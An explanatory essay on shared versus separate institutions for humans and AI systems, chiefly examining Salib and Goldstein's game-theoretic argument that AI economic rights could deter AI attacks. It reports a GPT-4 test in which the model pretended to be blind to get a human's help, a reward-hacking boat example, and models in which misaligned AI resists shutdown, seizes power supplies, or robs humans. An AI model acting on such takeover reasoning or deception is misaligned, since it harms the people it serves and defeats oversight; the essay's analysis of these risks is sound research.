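# Shared or Separate Institutions for Humans and AI Systems, and How Governance Arrangements Become Locked In

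## What would it mean for humans and AI systems to share institutions?

AI agents are computer programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. Companies already use them to write software, do market research and make purchases. If agents come to hold money, make contracts and take decisions on their own account, someone will have to decide which rules apply to them and who enforces those rules. Governments could have AI systems share the same laws, markets and political bodies as humans, or let them have their own, with agreed points of contact between the two. Either arrangement could be hard to reverse once enough people and money depend on it.

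An ordinary dispute illustrates the difference. An AI agent pays a cloud company $5,000 to use its computers for a week but never gets access to them. The agent asks for a refund and gets no answer.

Today the agent's owner sues, because the agent cannot. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that an agent is software and not a legal entity, so it can neither enter an agreement itself nor be liable under one. It can, however, form a contract for the person who uses it, as American law has allowed for about 25 years. Under a clause of the federal E-SIGN Act, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Courts have some room to decide when that condition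 holds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model state law, as probably covering deals in which software acts on both sides and no human reviews the terms. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer. The law treats the agent as a tool its owner used to place the order, so she shows that it was buying for her and gets her money back.

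Problems arise if the agent bought the computing time for a purpose of its own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out that, under present law, the seller faces no penalty for refusing to provide it. If the seller does provide it, the agent's owner can take the proceeds. The owner can also forbid the deal and threaten to delete an agent that disobeys. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Kolt discusses a nearly identical case, in which a supplier never delivers the data that an agent bought. He notes that the agent lacks standing, the right to bring a case before a court. The agent might get around this by paying a human to act for it, and platforms such as Rent-A-Human already offer humans for hire to AI agents.

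Under shared law, the agent sues the cloud company in its own name, in an ordinary court. The judge applies the same contract rules she would apply to a baker whose flour never arrived. If the agent wins, the refund goes into an account that the agent owns. If the agent had broken the contract instead, the court could take the damages from that account.

Under separate law, the dispute goes to a tribunal for AI agents. The tribunal might read both parties' logs, rule within seconds under a code written for software, and bar the seller from the agents' marketplace until it pays. This is simple when both parties are AI systems. If humans own the cloud company, the tribunal needs a way to enforce its rulings against them. Either the company must have agreed in advance to accept the rulings, or human courts must agree to enforce them, much as national courts now enforce foreign arbitration awards.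 Even with separate institutions, someone would still have to manage cases that involve both humans and AI systems.

Humans and AI systems fully share institutions when the same rules and bodies settle disputes among humans, among AI systems, and between the two. Today's institutions are neither fully shared nor separate, because a single body of law covers everyone but treats AI systems as property.

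### Four terms

An institution is a lasting set of rules together with the bodies that apply them. Marriage, for example, has rules about who may marry and what spouses owe each other, and registrars and family courts apply them. Property law, money and parliaments are also institutions.

Governance infrastructure means the systems that officials and courts use to apply the rules. Police can enforce a speed limit by sending fines because cars have number plates and a database links each plate to an owner. In the computing dispute, the infrastructure includes the payment record, the court's filing system and whatever register identifies each agent. An agent could have a legal right to sue but be unable to file a claim because the form requires a date of birth.

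Path dependence means that outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone differently. For example, someone walks around a puddle in a field, others follow the trodden grass, and ten years later the path still bends there, although the puddle dried up long ago.

Lock-in is an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely than before. Pouring the foundations of a house is a small example, because it limits an owner who could have built almost any house on the plot to those that fit the concrete. Path dependence does not guarantee lock-in. A footpath may bend because of a past accident, but anyone with a spade can straighten it.

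### Sharing by degrees and by layer

Humans and AI systems can share institutions to different degrees. A court could treat human and AI claimants identically, or it could admit AI claimants under special rules, like those courts apply to contracts made by children. It could also turn AI claimants away but enforce the rulings of an AI tribunal, or turn them away and ignore that tribunal's rulings.

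The degree of sharing can also differ between layers of institutions, as it already does for some humans. Salib and Goldstein give the example of non-citizens in the United States, who can enforce contracts in court but may not vote in federal elections. For AI systems, six layers matter most.

| Layer | Full sharing | Full separation |
|---|---|---|
| Property and contract | AI systems own things and make contracts under the same rules as humans | AI systems hold assets under their own code, which human law does not apply |
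| Courts | One set of courts hears every dispute, whoever the parties are | Human courts hear human cases, AI tribunals hear AI cases, and a joint procedure handles mixed ones |
| Money and markets | Humans and AI systems use the same currencies, banks and marketplaces | AI systems trade among themselves in their own currency and convert it to human money only at agreed gateways |
| Identity and registration | One system of registers covers every human, company and AI system that can own or owe | AI systems keep their own register, which human authorities consult on agreed terms |
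| Policing | One criminal code binds humans and AI systems, and both help to enforce it | Each group polices its own members and has a procedure for offences against the other |
| Political representation | AI systems vote and stand for the same offices as humans | AI systems choose their own governing bodies, which deal with human governments roughly as foreign states do |

Actual proposals would have humans and AI systems share some institutions but not others. Salib and Goldstein would have them share property, contract and the courts. They think political rights for AI systems are probably superfluous, and they argue against three other rights for the sake of human safety. An AI system with full privacy could develop dangerous capabilities in secret. One with a right to reproduce could copy itself until AI systems outnumbered humans many times over. A right to self-improvement could upset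 the balance of power so quickly that humans would no longer keep their promises.

*Against Coercion* (2026) contains a more sweeping plan, in which AI systems have legal personhood and own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing resources they need to exist. Humans and AI systems would also share policing. If one superintelligent system tried to seize power, the remaining human and digital citizens would have a common interest in stopping it. The AI systems' property rights would be inalienable, like a human's right to bodily integrity. Taken literally, this means an AI system that lost a lawsuit could not be made to give up the machine it runs on, however much it owed, so cloud companies might hesitate to lend to AI systems.

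The layers also depend on one another. A shared court cannot hear a claimant that nobody can identify, and identity is hard to define for software. Suppose that the agent in the computing dispute makes three hundred copies of itself after paying. It is then unclear which of them holds the claim to the refund. Courts have had little reason to settle this question for human claimants, who cannot be copied. The problem would be worse in the political layer, because an agent could multiply its votes by copying itself.

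### AI systems as governed parties and as governors

So far the agent has been governed by rules and has used them. AI systems can also govern, by writing rules, interpreting them or enforcing them against others. Kolt describes two roles for a governed agent. It is a "subject" of law when it follows or breaks a rule, as when a start-up's research agent collects material from websites whose terms forbid it. It is a "consumer" of law when it uses contracts and courts to pursue its goals, as the cheated agent does under shared law.

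AI systems have begun to play a modest part in governing, though they have no rights under the laws they have helped to draft. Kolt cites a Brazilian city whose government used ChatGPT in 2023 to draft an ordinance on water meters. The United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to use AI in national legislation, and some American federal judges have used AI output when researching cases and drafting opinions.

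AI systems could therefore have one role without the other. They could draft half of a country's statutes and own nothing, or they could own a great deal, trade and sue under laws that only humans make. In the computing dispute, which court hears the agent is a separate question from who sits as judge, since humans could staff a tribunal for AI agents and an AI system could decide cases in an ordinary court.

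Kolt worries that the same AI system could both help write rules and be subject to them. A system that helps write the rules on cryptocurrency and also trades online could make them lenient for itself and other agents. His closest current example is the document that the AI company Anthropic calls a constitution and uses to shape the behaviour of its Claude models. Its listed authors include five employees and "several Claude models", which in many cases supplied first-draft text. The document is company guidance, not a statute, but the models did help write rules for models, at the company's request.

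### Legal personhood

To sue in its own name, an AI agent would have to be a legal person, which is anything that can hold rights and owe duties of its own under the law. The everyday example is a company. When a bakery company takes out a loan, the company owes the money, not its shareholders. The company can also own ovens, sign a lease, sue its flour supplier and be sued. It does not vote in general elections or sit in parliament, and its legal status does not depend on having feelings.

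A legislature can therefore grant some of the rights that make up legal personhood and withhold the rest. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which nearly every jurisdiction already gives to corporations. These economic rights depend on each other. An agent gains little from a contract if someone else can lawfully seize its earnings, and little from owning property if others may destroy it at will, because any offer they make is then close to a threat. The argument concerns how AI systems would behave and takes no position on whether they are conscious. It rests on a game-theoretic model in which steady trade leaves both humans and AI systems better off than attack.

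The comparison with companies is weaker when it comes to punishment. A company acts only through people, so a court that wants to stop a fraud can question the directors and send them to prison. An AI agent acts by itself. Kolt considers alternatives to prison, including deregistering an agent, confiscating its assets, and altering or destroying it, and finds problems with all of them. Developers may not want to build in such penalties, humans may be unable to impose them on agents more capable than they are, and it is unclear whether they would deter an agent whose motives differ from those of humans and companies. Salib and Goldstein reply that punishment fails today because AI systems have nothing to lose, and that owning property would change that. Their answer works for an agent that wants things money can buy, but Kolt is unsure what agents would want.

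Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could be a legal person in a 1992 law review article, which Kolt cites in the earlier *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Critics worry that corporate personhood could become a precedent for AI personhood. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) holds that the American tradition reserved rights such as free speech for human beings. He still expects some political recognition of AI personhood, because law proceeds by analogy and advocates can point to the rights of corporations. A few American states have already passed laws to rule out AI personhood. Kolt adds that companies have had considerable success in shaping the law to suit themselves, even though they can't vote.

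### Hanson's question

In a 2009 blog post called "Prefer Law to Values", the economist Robin Hanson argued that the most important thing with robots is to have a law that both they and humans can accept. He wanted robots to keep the peace among themselves by the same law that they used with humans. Someone who had to emigrate, he wrote, would look for a country where she could prosper and where others would not rob or kill her, and she would hardly choose by surveying the inhabitants' values. Hanson thought that his students and the experts at a workshop he attended had both missed this point. Most of the students wanted weak robots that were easy to kill, while the experts were content with powerful robots as long as they had the right values.

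The next year, Hanson (2010) made this advice more exact in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written that a powerful AI system with the wrong values would lead to disaster by human standards. Hanson recommended that humans and machines live intermingled, so that alliances would form across the divide, and that they use "the same (or at least similar) institutions" to keep peace both within and between the two groups, with as few formal differences in treatment as possible. A later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, repeats this advice and also recommends strict enforcement of the contracts by which an older generation provides for its retirement.

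Hanson argued that a fixation on robots' values was crowding out more useful worries, though he said outright that he did not think robots harmless or their values irrelevant. His advice is also stricter than Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which would withhold some rights from AI systems and so formally treat them differently. He was less sure about politics, conceding in the 2009 post that people in a democracy might reasonably fear a large number of newcomers who could vote to overturn the law that everyone had been prospering under.

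## Would economic rights give AI systems a reason to keep the peace?

Hanson wanted robots and humans to live under one law, but that helps only if a powerful AI system has a reason to keep obeying it. Salib and Goldstein think trade would provide that reason. An AI system that can earn money, keep it and spend it on its own goals would risk losing all of that by starting a war. They develop this argument using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

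### Which AI systems the argument covers

The argument concerns misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ at least partly from the ones humans want them to have. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding it when it does what they want, rather than by writing goals into it, so it may pick up a goal that was merely correlated with the rewards. In one case, developers trained a system to steer a boat in a racing video game and gave it points for hitting balloons along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few balloons repeatedly, and never finished the race.

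The systems must also be able to reason strategically, which means predicting what others will do and planning around it. During a safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a human to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind.

The last premise is that the AI system has moderate power, meaning it has some chance of escaping or defeating humans but would run a real risk by trying. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, whatever its goals. Salib and Goldstein give GPT-4 as an example, since its owner could switch it off at once. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. The moderate tier is wide and could include a system far more intelligent than any human, as long as it would still lose something in a war or humans still had something it wanted to buy.

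### The game under today's law

The model treats humans as one player and AI systems as the other, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting an AI system down, retraining it to have different goals, or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Since a limited attack would invite retaliation, an attacker tries to disable the other side permanently. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan suggests that the two sides could leave each other alone under a deal in which the AI system does as it likes with Jupiter and humans keep Earth.

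| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems leave humans alone** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI systems therefore do better by attacking in both cases, and because the table is symmetrical, so do humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, but if both held back, each would get 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

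The exact numbers are unimportant, but their order depends on the assumptions that a winner gains the resources the loser would have used, that striking first is better than defending, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. Current law also gives an AI system's owner little reason for restraint. Suppose a company has a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 percent and can replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The company gets the whole benefit of the switch, but if the old system fights back, everyone is in danger, because police and governments would take the company's side.

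### How small trades change the best strategy

Nobody could enforce a contract in which humans and AI systems agreed not to attack each other, because an attack might leave no courts and nobody to bring the case. Salib and Goldstein therefore turn to ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

A single sale is also a prisoner's dilemma when nobody enforces contracts. A buyer who has the vaccine does better by not paying, and a seller who has the money does better by not delivering. Each expects the other to cheat, so the sale never happens. A court changes this by making whoever cheats pay what they owe, though both sides bear some costs.

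| One sale | Payoffs without enforcement | Payoffs with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side performs | 1 each | 1 each |
| One side cheats | Cheat 5, victim 0 | 2 each |
| Both sides perform | 3 each | 3 each |

With enforcement, both sides do best by keeping their word. A gain of 3 still looks tiny next to the 5,000 for a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, whereas the two sides can make another sale tomorrow. After 1,667 sales, each side has 5,001. Once sales can repeat indefinitely, the choice between war and trade looks like this:

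| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems trade** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

If AI systems can make contracts with humans, a system does best by trading when it expects humans to trade, but it still does best by attacking when it expects an attack. Contracts therefore make peace stable without ruling out war, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein would grant rights before AI systems are dangerous, partly to show that humans intend to trade, although making that intention believable is a separate problem.

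The model requires courts that enforce contracts between humans and AI systems, but humans and AI systems don't have to share every institution. For example, two AI systems could settle a dispute between themselves in their own tribunal without affecting any of the model's payoffs.

Filan questions whether courts are necessary, since he would never sue over most of what he buys, because a lawsuit would cost more than the goods, and companies mostly behave well to protect their reputations. Salib agrees that reputation matters a lot, but thinks it depends on law. Apple could hardly rely on its reputation if anyone with the passwords to its bank accounts could lawfully empty them, and an AI system's owner can lawfully do that to the system today. Reputation alone works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, whereas trade between humans and millions of AI systems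 would mostly be between strangers.

Human history gives the idea some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research by the economist Saumitra Jha, who found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. In a randomised trial by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Results on wars between countries are more mixed. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. All of this evidence concerns humans, who have similar abilities and cannot run the economy without each other. It therefore supports only the easier half of the model, that trade can calm a rivalry between rough equals.

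### The trades must lie ahead

The figure of 1,667 sales makes peace look easier to keep than it is. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier earnings, so its choice would depend on the value of future trade alone, and all 1,667 sales would have to be still to come. An AI system that expected only another hundred sales would gain more by attacking, even after a century of peaceful trade.

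Salib and Goldstein acknowledge part of this, noting that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round. If both sides knew that trade would end on a certain date, each would do best by attacking just before it. Expecting this, each would want to attack a little earlier, and so on back to the present. In practice nobody would know the exact date, but an AI system that expected human work to lose its value within a few years would have a rough idea of it.

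Impatience causes a similar problem. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just raise the number of sales needed. That is true only if both sides are patient enough. A gain of 3 per sale, repeated forever, is worth more than 5,000 today only if each sale is worth at most 0.06 percent less than the one before. At one sale a day, that is a discount rate of about 20 percent a year. An AI system that discounted the future more steeply would prefer to attack, no matter how many sales it expected.

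The same limit applies when a system fears humans. It would also prefer to attack if it believed there was more than a 0.06 percent chance each day that humans would cancel its rights and shut it down. The model's numbers are illustrative, so the 20 percent figure is not a prediction. Bigger or more frequent trades would raise the limit but not remove it.

### Why protection from harm would not be enough

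Many proposals for AI rights resemble animal welfare law. They would forbid humans to delete an AI system or change its goals without good reason, but the owner would still decide what it works on. In Salib and Goldstein's model of these proposals, humans choose between exploiting AI systems and leaving them alone, and AI systems choose between attacking and obeying.

| | Humans exploit AI systems | Humans leave AI systems alone |
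|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems obey** | AI systems 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

Welfare protection gives an exploited AI system 1,500 if it obeys, more than the 1,000 it would get from war. Humans get 3,500 from exploiting it and only 3,000 from leaving it alone, so the stable result is peaceful exploitation. Humans would be in more danger if they left the AI system alone, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking.

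This peace also depends on the starting numbers. Suppose a successful one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans then have to give up more than 1,000 of this to keep an exploited AI system from rebelling. But they prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone only if they keep more than 3,000, which means giving up less than 999. No level of protection satisfies both conditions.

A more general weakness of promising AI systems better treatment is that humans give something up with every improvement, so they are always tempted to break the promise. Salib and Goldstein point to factory farming, which is legal and common although many people accept that animals suffer. A contract is easier to keep because both sides gain from it.

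The comparison is not quite even, however, because in the model trade repeats indefinitely while exploitation happens once. An AI system guaranteed an hour of free computing time every day would also have something valuable to lose by attacking. The argument against welfare rights therefore depends mainly on whether humans would keep paying for them. That worry is reasonable, but a protected allowance could still supplement contracts, particularly for AI systems that have little to sell.

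### Would human work stay worth buying?

Trade can keep the peace only if humans have something to offer. They own land, minerals and computers, which AI systems would want, but this trade would end once AI systems had bought what they needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would then work only if AI systems still wanted human labour.

They give some reasons why humans might remain better than AI systems at certain jobs for a while. Training data may be scarce in some fields, and robots may be clumsier than human hands at delicate work. AI systems that learned from human writing might even prefer that humans do certain things. They don't expect this to last forever, so their long-run case rests on comparative advantage, the principle that a party can gain by hiring someone slower than itself if that frees it for more valuable work. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could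 do her taxes in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300.

Time limits the lawyer, but an AI system can copy itself, so its limit must be something else, such as computer chips or electricity. The result depends heavily on which resource it is.

Suppose a data centre needs a repair. A human technician would take ten hours, a full working day. A robot run by an AI system would take one hour, occupying one advanced chip and using 3 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Keeping the technician fed, housed and warm for the day takes 100 kilowatt-hours, including the energy used to grow her food. For simplicity, suppose she needs nothing else.

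| | Chips are scarce | Chips become plentiful | Electricity is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an hour on the chip | $400 | $10 | Close to $0 |
| Price of a kilowatt-hour | $0.20 | $0.20 | $5 |
| Cost if the AI system does the repair | $400.60 | $10.60 | $15 |
| Cost of the technician's living for the day | $20 | $20 | $500 |
| Wage that suits both sides | Between $20 and about $400 | None | None |

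When chips are scarce, the AI system hires the technician even though it could do the job ten times faster, and she might earn $300 for the day. Salib and Goldstein have this case in mind when they say humans could become very rich, because AI systems would pay well for anything that frees their chips.

When factories produce enough chips to bring their price down to $10 an hour, the AI system will pay her no more than $10.60. She can still do the repair, and the AI system may still gain by hiring her at a low enough wage, but she could not survive on that wage. Comparative advantage guarantees that some wage would suit the buyer, but not that anyone can live on it.

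The last column is the worst for peace. The technician does one repair a day, and the electricity that supports her for that day would let the AI system do about 33. The AI system would therefore gain more by taking her electricity than by buying her work. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a capable AI system would get around the shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors. Fusion would help less with land, which is also needed to grow the technician's food and which nobody can manufacture in quantity. If AI systems wanted the farmland that feeds her for solar panels or data centres, she could face the same problem even with cheap power. She might live on rent if she owned the land, although whether property law would protect her is a separate question.

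To keep human work valuable, Salib and Goldstein suggest that governments could forbid AI systems from getting better at certain jobs that humans still do best. They admit that this would also limit what humans can buy from AI systems. The rule would be hardest to keep when it mattered most, since every company would profit by breaking it.

### When rights would raise the risk

Money buys chips, data and influence, so rights could help an AI system grow strong enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein set out the conditions under which rights would make things worse:

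1. The AI system has moderate power when it receives rights.
2. It can use those rights to increase its power meaningfully.
3. Its power grows so much that it becomes a high-power system, which no longer faces meaningful costs from attacking humans and no longer gains from trading with them.

If a moderate-power system never grows that strong, they expect rights to make war less likely. They think rights make little difference to systems in the other two tiers. If the first candidates for rights are already high-power systems, they write, "We are dead either way." They think humans can control a low-power system whether or not it has rights. This is partly true by definition, since they would not call a system low-power if some more resources would make it a serious threat.

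The conditions are plausible. The proposal is meant for systems of moderate power, so any successful use of it meets the first. An AI system with money can buy computing power, which makes the second likely unless the law prevents it. The main disagreement is over the third, which Salib and Goldstein think is very hard to meet. To fight without significant losses, a system would need weapons that kill humans, leave factories and power plants intact, and work too fast for humans to destroy anything in response.

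They give the example of a war that would destroy 20 percent of the world's resources and that each side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both do better under any deal that gives each of them more than that. The result is less reassuring if the AI system is stronger. With a 90 percent chance of winning, it can expect 72 percent from war, and humans can expect 8 percent. Both sides can still do better with peace, but only if humans accept less than 28 percent. An AI system could thus keep the peace while humans' share shrank.

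Salib and Goldstein object to welfare rights partly because of the Thucydides trap, in which a side that is stronger now but expects to be weaker later is tempted to strike first. They think trade avoids the trap because it makes both sides richer. But trade could recreate the trap if it also makes AI systems powerful, and humans who saw this coming would have a reason to cancel AI systems' economic rights while they still could.

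Salib and Goldstein answer the charge that rights raise the risk of war by arguing that war is close to certain without rights, so the worst that rights can do is delay it. A delay could still do harm, because humans would have had some chance against a moderate-power system in an earlier war and might have learned from the experience. The argument also assumes that today's situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein say that other games could describe it, including one in which both sides would choose peace if each trusted the other. They picked the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. That is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it also makes the remedy look safer, because a policy cannot add much risk to a situation that is already heading for war. If humans and AI systems had a fair chance of peace under present law, giving AI systems the means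 to grow could lower that chance.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not spend money on weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight. They might have to keep records of how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how much an offence helped the system become highly powerful, since buying a banned chip cluster may cause no immediate harm.

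Humans could also give AI systems more to lose from a war. An emergency shutdown system would deter an attack even if it sometimes failed, and so would a mechanism for crippling the production of advanced chips, which AI systems need far more than humans do. Such a mechanism would be dangerous to build, because someone could do great damage by triggering it by mistake or for blackmail.

### Copies and damages

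The model represents all AI systems as one player. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, but they think a single player may be realistic at first, because millions of copies that share the same goals and can coordinate would act as one decision-maker. A court would have to settle the question, and it might treat the weights, each running copy, or even each session as the legal person.

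If each running copy were a separate legal person, a copy could borrow $100,000, pass the money to another copy with the same goals and shut itself down. The lender would have a claim against a debtor that no longer exists, and the debtor would have lost nothing if it cared only about a goal that the surviving copy would keep pursuing. If the weights were the legal person, all copies would share one account and one set of debts. The lender could then collect from the account, and each copy would have a reason to stop the others from cheating. But an honest copy could lose its savings because of fraud by a copy it had never been in contact with. Shared liability seems the better starting point for copies with the same goals, because the threat of losing money could then deter fraud.

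Harm to third parties raises a similar problem. An AI system with its own money can pay damages, and Salib and Goldstein value this because courts could match the penalty to the offence. But an AI system with $20,000 that causes an accident costing $5 million can pay only a small part of the damages. If its developer had no responsibility for the rest, companies would have an incentive to release risky systems as independent persons and leave the victims with the loss. A legislature could avoid this by making developers liable for whatever the AI system cannot pay, or by requiring AI systems to carry insurance before they trade. But liable developers would want to keep control of their systems, which would reduce the independence that the rights are meant to give.

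The rules for humans who harm AI systems need not match the rules for AI systems that harm humans. Salib and Goldstein think it essential that AI systems can sue humans who harm them on purpose. They are less sure about careless harm, because if AI systems are much better than humans at avoiding accidents, it might be more efficient to leave them to protect themselves.

### The wider case for AI freedom

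In *Consider Granting AIs Freedom* (2024), the researcher Matthew Barnett argues, like Salib and Goldstein, that an AI agent with a lawful way to pursue its goals has less reason to deceive or rebel. He also argues that the preferences of sophisticated agents may matter morally in themselves, so keeping such agents as property could wrong them. Salib and Goldstein avoid relying on this argument because philosophers disagree about which beings matter morally and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. They note that the rights they propose would also benefit AI systems that turned out to matter morally, by letting them choose for themselves.

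If AI systems should have rights only because this makes humans safer, humans can withdraw them once the rights no longer do that. If AI systems have a moral claim to rights, anyone who wants to withdraw them needs a much stronger justification, and some risk to humans may not be enough.

Opponents would give AI systems no legal rights, especially property rights, until humans are confident that the systems share their values. They argue that a selfish AI system far more capable than humans could lawfully take over the economy and leave humans with nothing. Supporters of rights reply that nobody would accept this rule for humans. Children's rights don't depend on their agreeing with their parents, and societies punish people after they harm others. The comparison with children is limited, however, because humans have had thousands of years to learn how to hand a society on to their children,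 and children usually care about their parents. There may also be only one chance to get the arrangement with AI systems right.

Waiting to grant economic rights until AI systems share human values would also defeat the purpose Salib and Goldstein give those rights. A system that already wants what humans want has little need of an economic incentive to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein propose the rights for misaligned systems that humans have failed to prevent and cannot safely control, so the proposal makes most sense for a government that expects to face such systems whatever it does. A government that could still stop companies from building them would have a better option, and Salib and Goldstein allow that a ban might be wise if it were feasible.

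## Would shared property law protect humans whose work is no longer needed?

The peace Salib and Goldstein describe depends on AI systems wanting to hire humans, but Hanson thought humans could be safe even after they stopped being useful. In a 2009 post, he compared living among vastly more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree has little work to offer, so she hardly cares whether the locals value her skills. She wants low prices, some company she likes, and neighbours who are law-abiding enough not to take her savings. Hanson expected humans to have a long and prosperous future under shared law. In a very rich economy, even a modest income would buy them "a comfortable if not central place".

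The comparison leaves out two things that protect human retirees. Their neighbours expect to grow old themselves, and most people feel some sympathy for the elderly. AI systems may neither age nor feel sympathy, so humans would have to rely on the systems' self-interest to keep them from taking human property without consent or fair payment.

### Why robbing humans might be a bad bet

The researcher Katja Grace at first doubted Hanson, then partly came to agree with him. On the face of it, a powerful AI system should take a human's property whenever the extra value it could produce with that property exceeds the cost of the theft. Suppose a retired farmer grows $3,000 of wheat a year on a field where a machine could grow $30,000. Once machines can outproduce humans with every kind of property, the same reasoning would apply to every human's property.

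Grace objects that this calculation involves one AI system and one human, whereas law depends on large groups. She describes law as a commitment by everyone in a large group to side with the victim whenever somebody tries to dominate someone weaker. AI systems that wanted to rob humans would have to win over members holding most of the group's power at about the same time. Any system they approached could report them, and each new recruit would make discovery more likely. If they succeeded, they would be left in a smaller group that had just shown how to plunder a minority, and each would have reason to fear being in the next minority.

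This reasoning applies even to agents with no sympathy, although Grace expects such agents could organise a robbery somewhat more easily. She offers little evidence. She thinks even hated groups, such as criminals and some foreigners, usually fare better than they would without law, but she had not looked into it extensively.

She also described when the law would fail. A system stronger than all the others combined could rob them without help. If society has one obvious dividing line, the stronger side hardly needs to recruit, because each member already expects the rest to join in. Robbing the weaker side would also look like a special case, so the winners would have less to fear afterwards. Grace therefore hoped for a wide variety of robots and human-machine mixtures, which would blur the line. She thought it would be terrible to give humans and robots different laws from the start, as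 if they were foreign nations, because separate institutions would establish in advance which side to rob.

### Property as a focal point

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, turns this line of thought into a proposal in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). He argues that AI systems should have the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts, because they would then depend on secure property as much as humans do. In his view, humans could live off land, shares and other things they own even if AI systems did not want their labour.

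Assadi's argument relies on the idea of a focal point, the solution that parties settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. Two friends who lose each other in a foreign city might both go to the main railway station, even though the town hall would work just as well. Assadi thinks respect for existing property works the same way. Each owner leaves the others' property alone because she expects them to leave hers alone. If a coalition of AI systems stripped humans of everything, its members could no longer count on each other to respect their property.

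Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion excluding federal property. Forty-nine states are enough to change the Constitution, and they would easily win a war. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason is that taking Alaska's wealth would make every other owner in the country stop trusting property law.

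Assadi also cites War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned peasants' crops and eliminated private trade between 1918 and 1921. According to the figures he gives in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Filan, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their population.

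Russia was also fighting a civil war straight after a world war, so the policy was not the only cause of the collapse. The bigger problem with the comparison is that the Bolsheviks attacked property throughout the economy, whereas AI systems might rob only humans and leave every working factory with its owner. The Russian collapse is good evidence that a complex economy needs secure property, but much weaker evidence that robbing one idle group would harm the economy. Alaska is closer to that case, but it is a thought experiment, and Alaskans work, vote and have relatives in other states.

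Assadi's second argument concerns the companies that build AI systems. If AI systems could keep their wages, a company would recover its training costs only by building systems that chose to pay it back. Filan objects that a company able to build such systems would hardly need property rights to keep humans safe. Assadi replies that the first systems may well be easy to align, but values could drift over many generations, so humans would want a legal order that still protected them if that happened.

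### How much fear would it take?

A simple illustrative model, not Assadi's own, shows how strong the fear of being next would have to be to protect humans. In the model, humans own a share h of all wealth, and AI systems own the rest. The AI systems take everything humans own and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Because property is now less secure, each AI system then has a probability p of losing everything.

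An AI system that started with wealth w ends up with w/(1 − h) if it escapes, and with nothing if it doesn't. On average it gets (1 − p) × w/(1 − h). This is more than w only if p is smaller than h.

| Humans' share of all wealth | What an AI system with $8 million has after the taking | Taking pays if the chance of losing everything is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $16 million | 50% |
| 20% | $10 million | 20% |
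| 1% | $8.08 million | 1% |

AI systems would gain less by seizing human property if humans owned a hundredth of all wealth rather than a fifth, so a weaker fear of the consequences would be enough to deter them. Humans are therefore safer when they own a small part of a huge economy. Their share could shrink to that level without any theft. Suppose the world's wealth grows by 10 percent a year while human wealth, after living costs, grows by 2 percent. If humans start with 80 percent of the total, after thirty years they have about 8 percent, although they are 81 percent richer than before. The temptation to rob them would be greatest in the early years, when AI systems would probably still need some human help.

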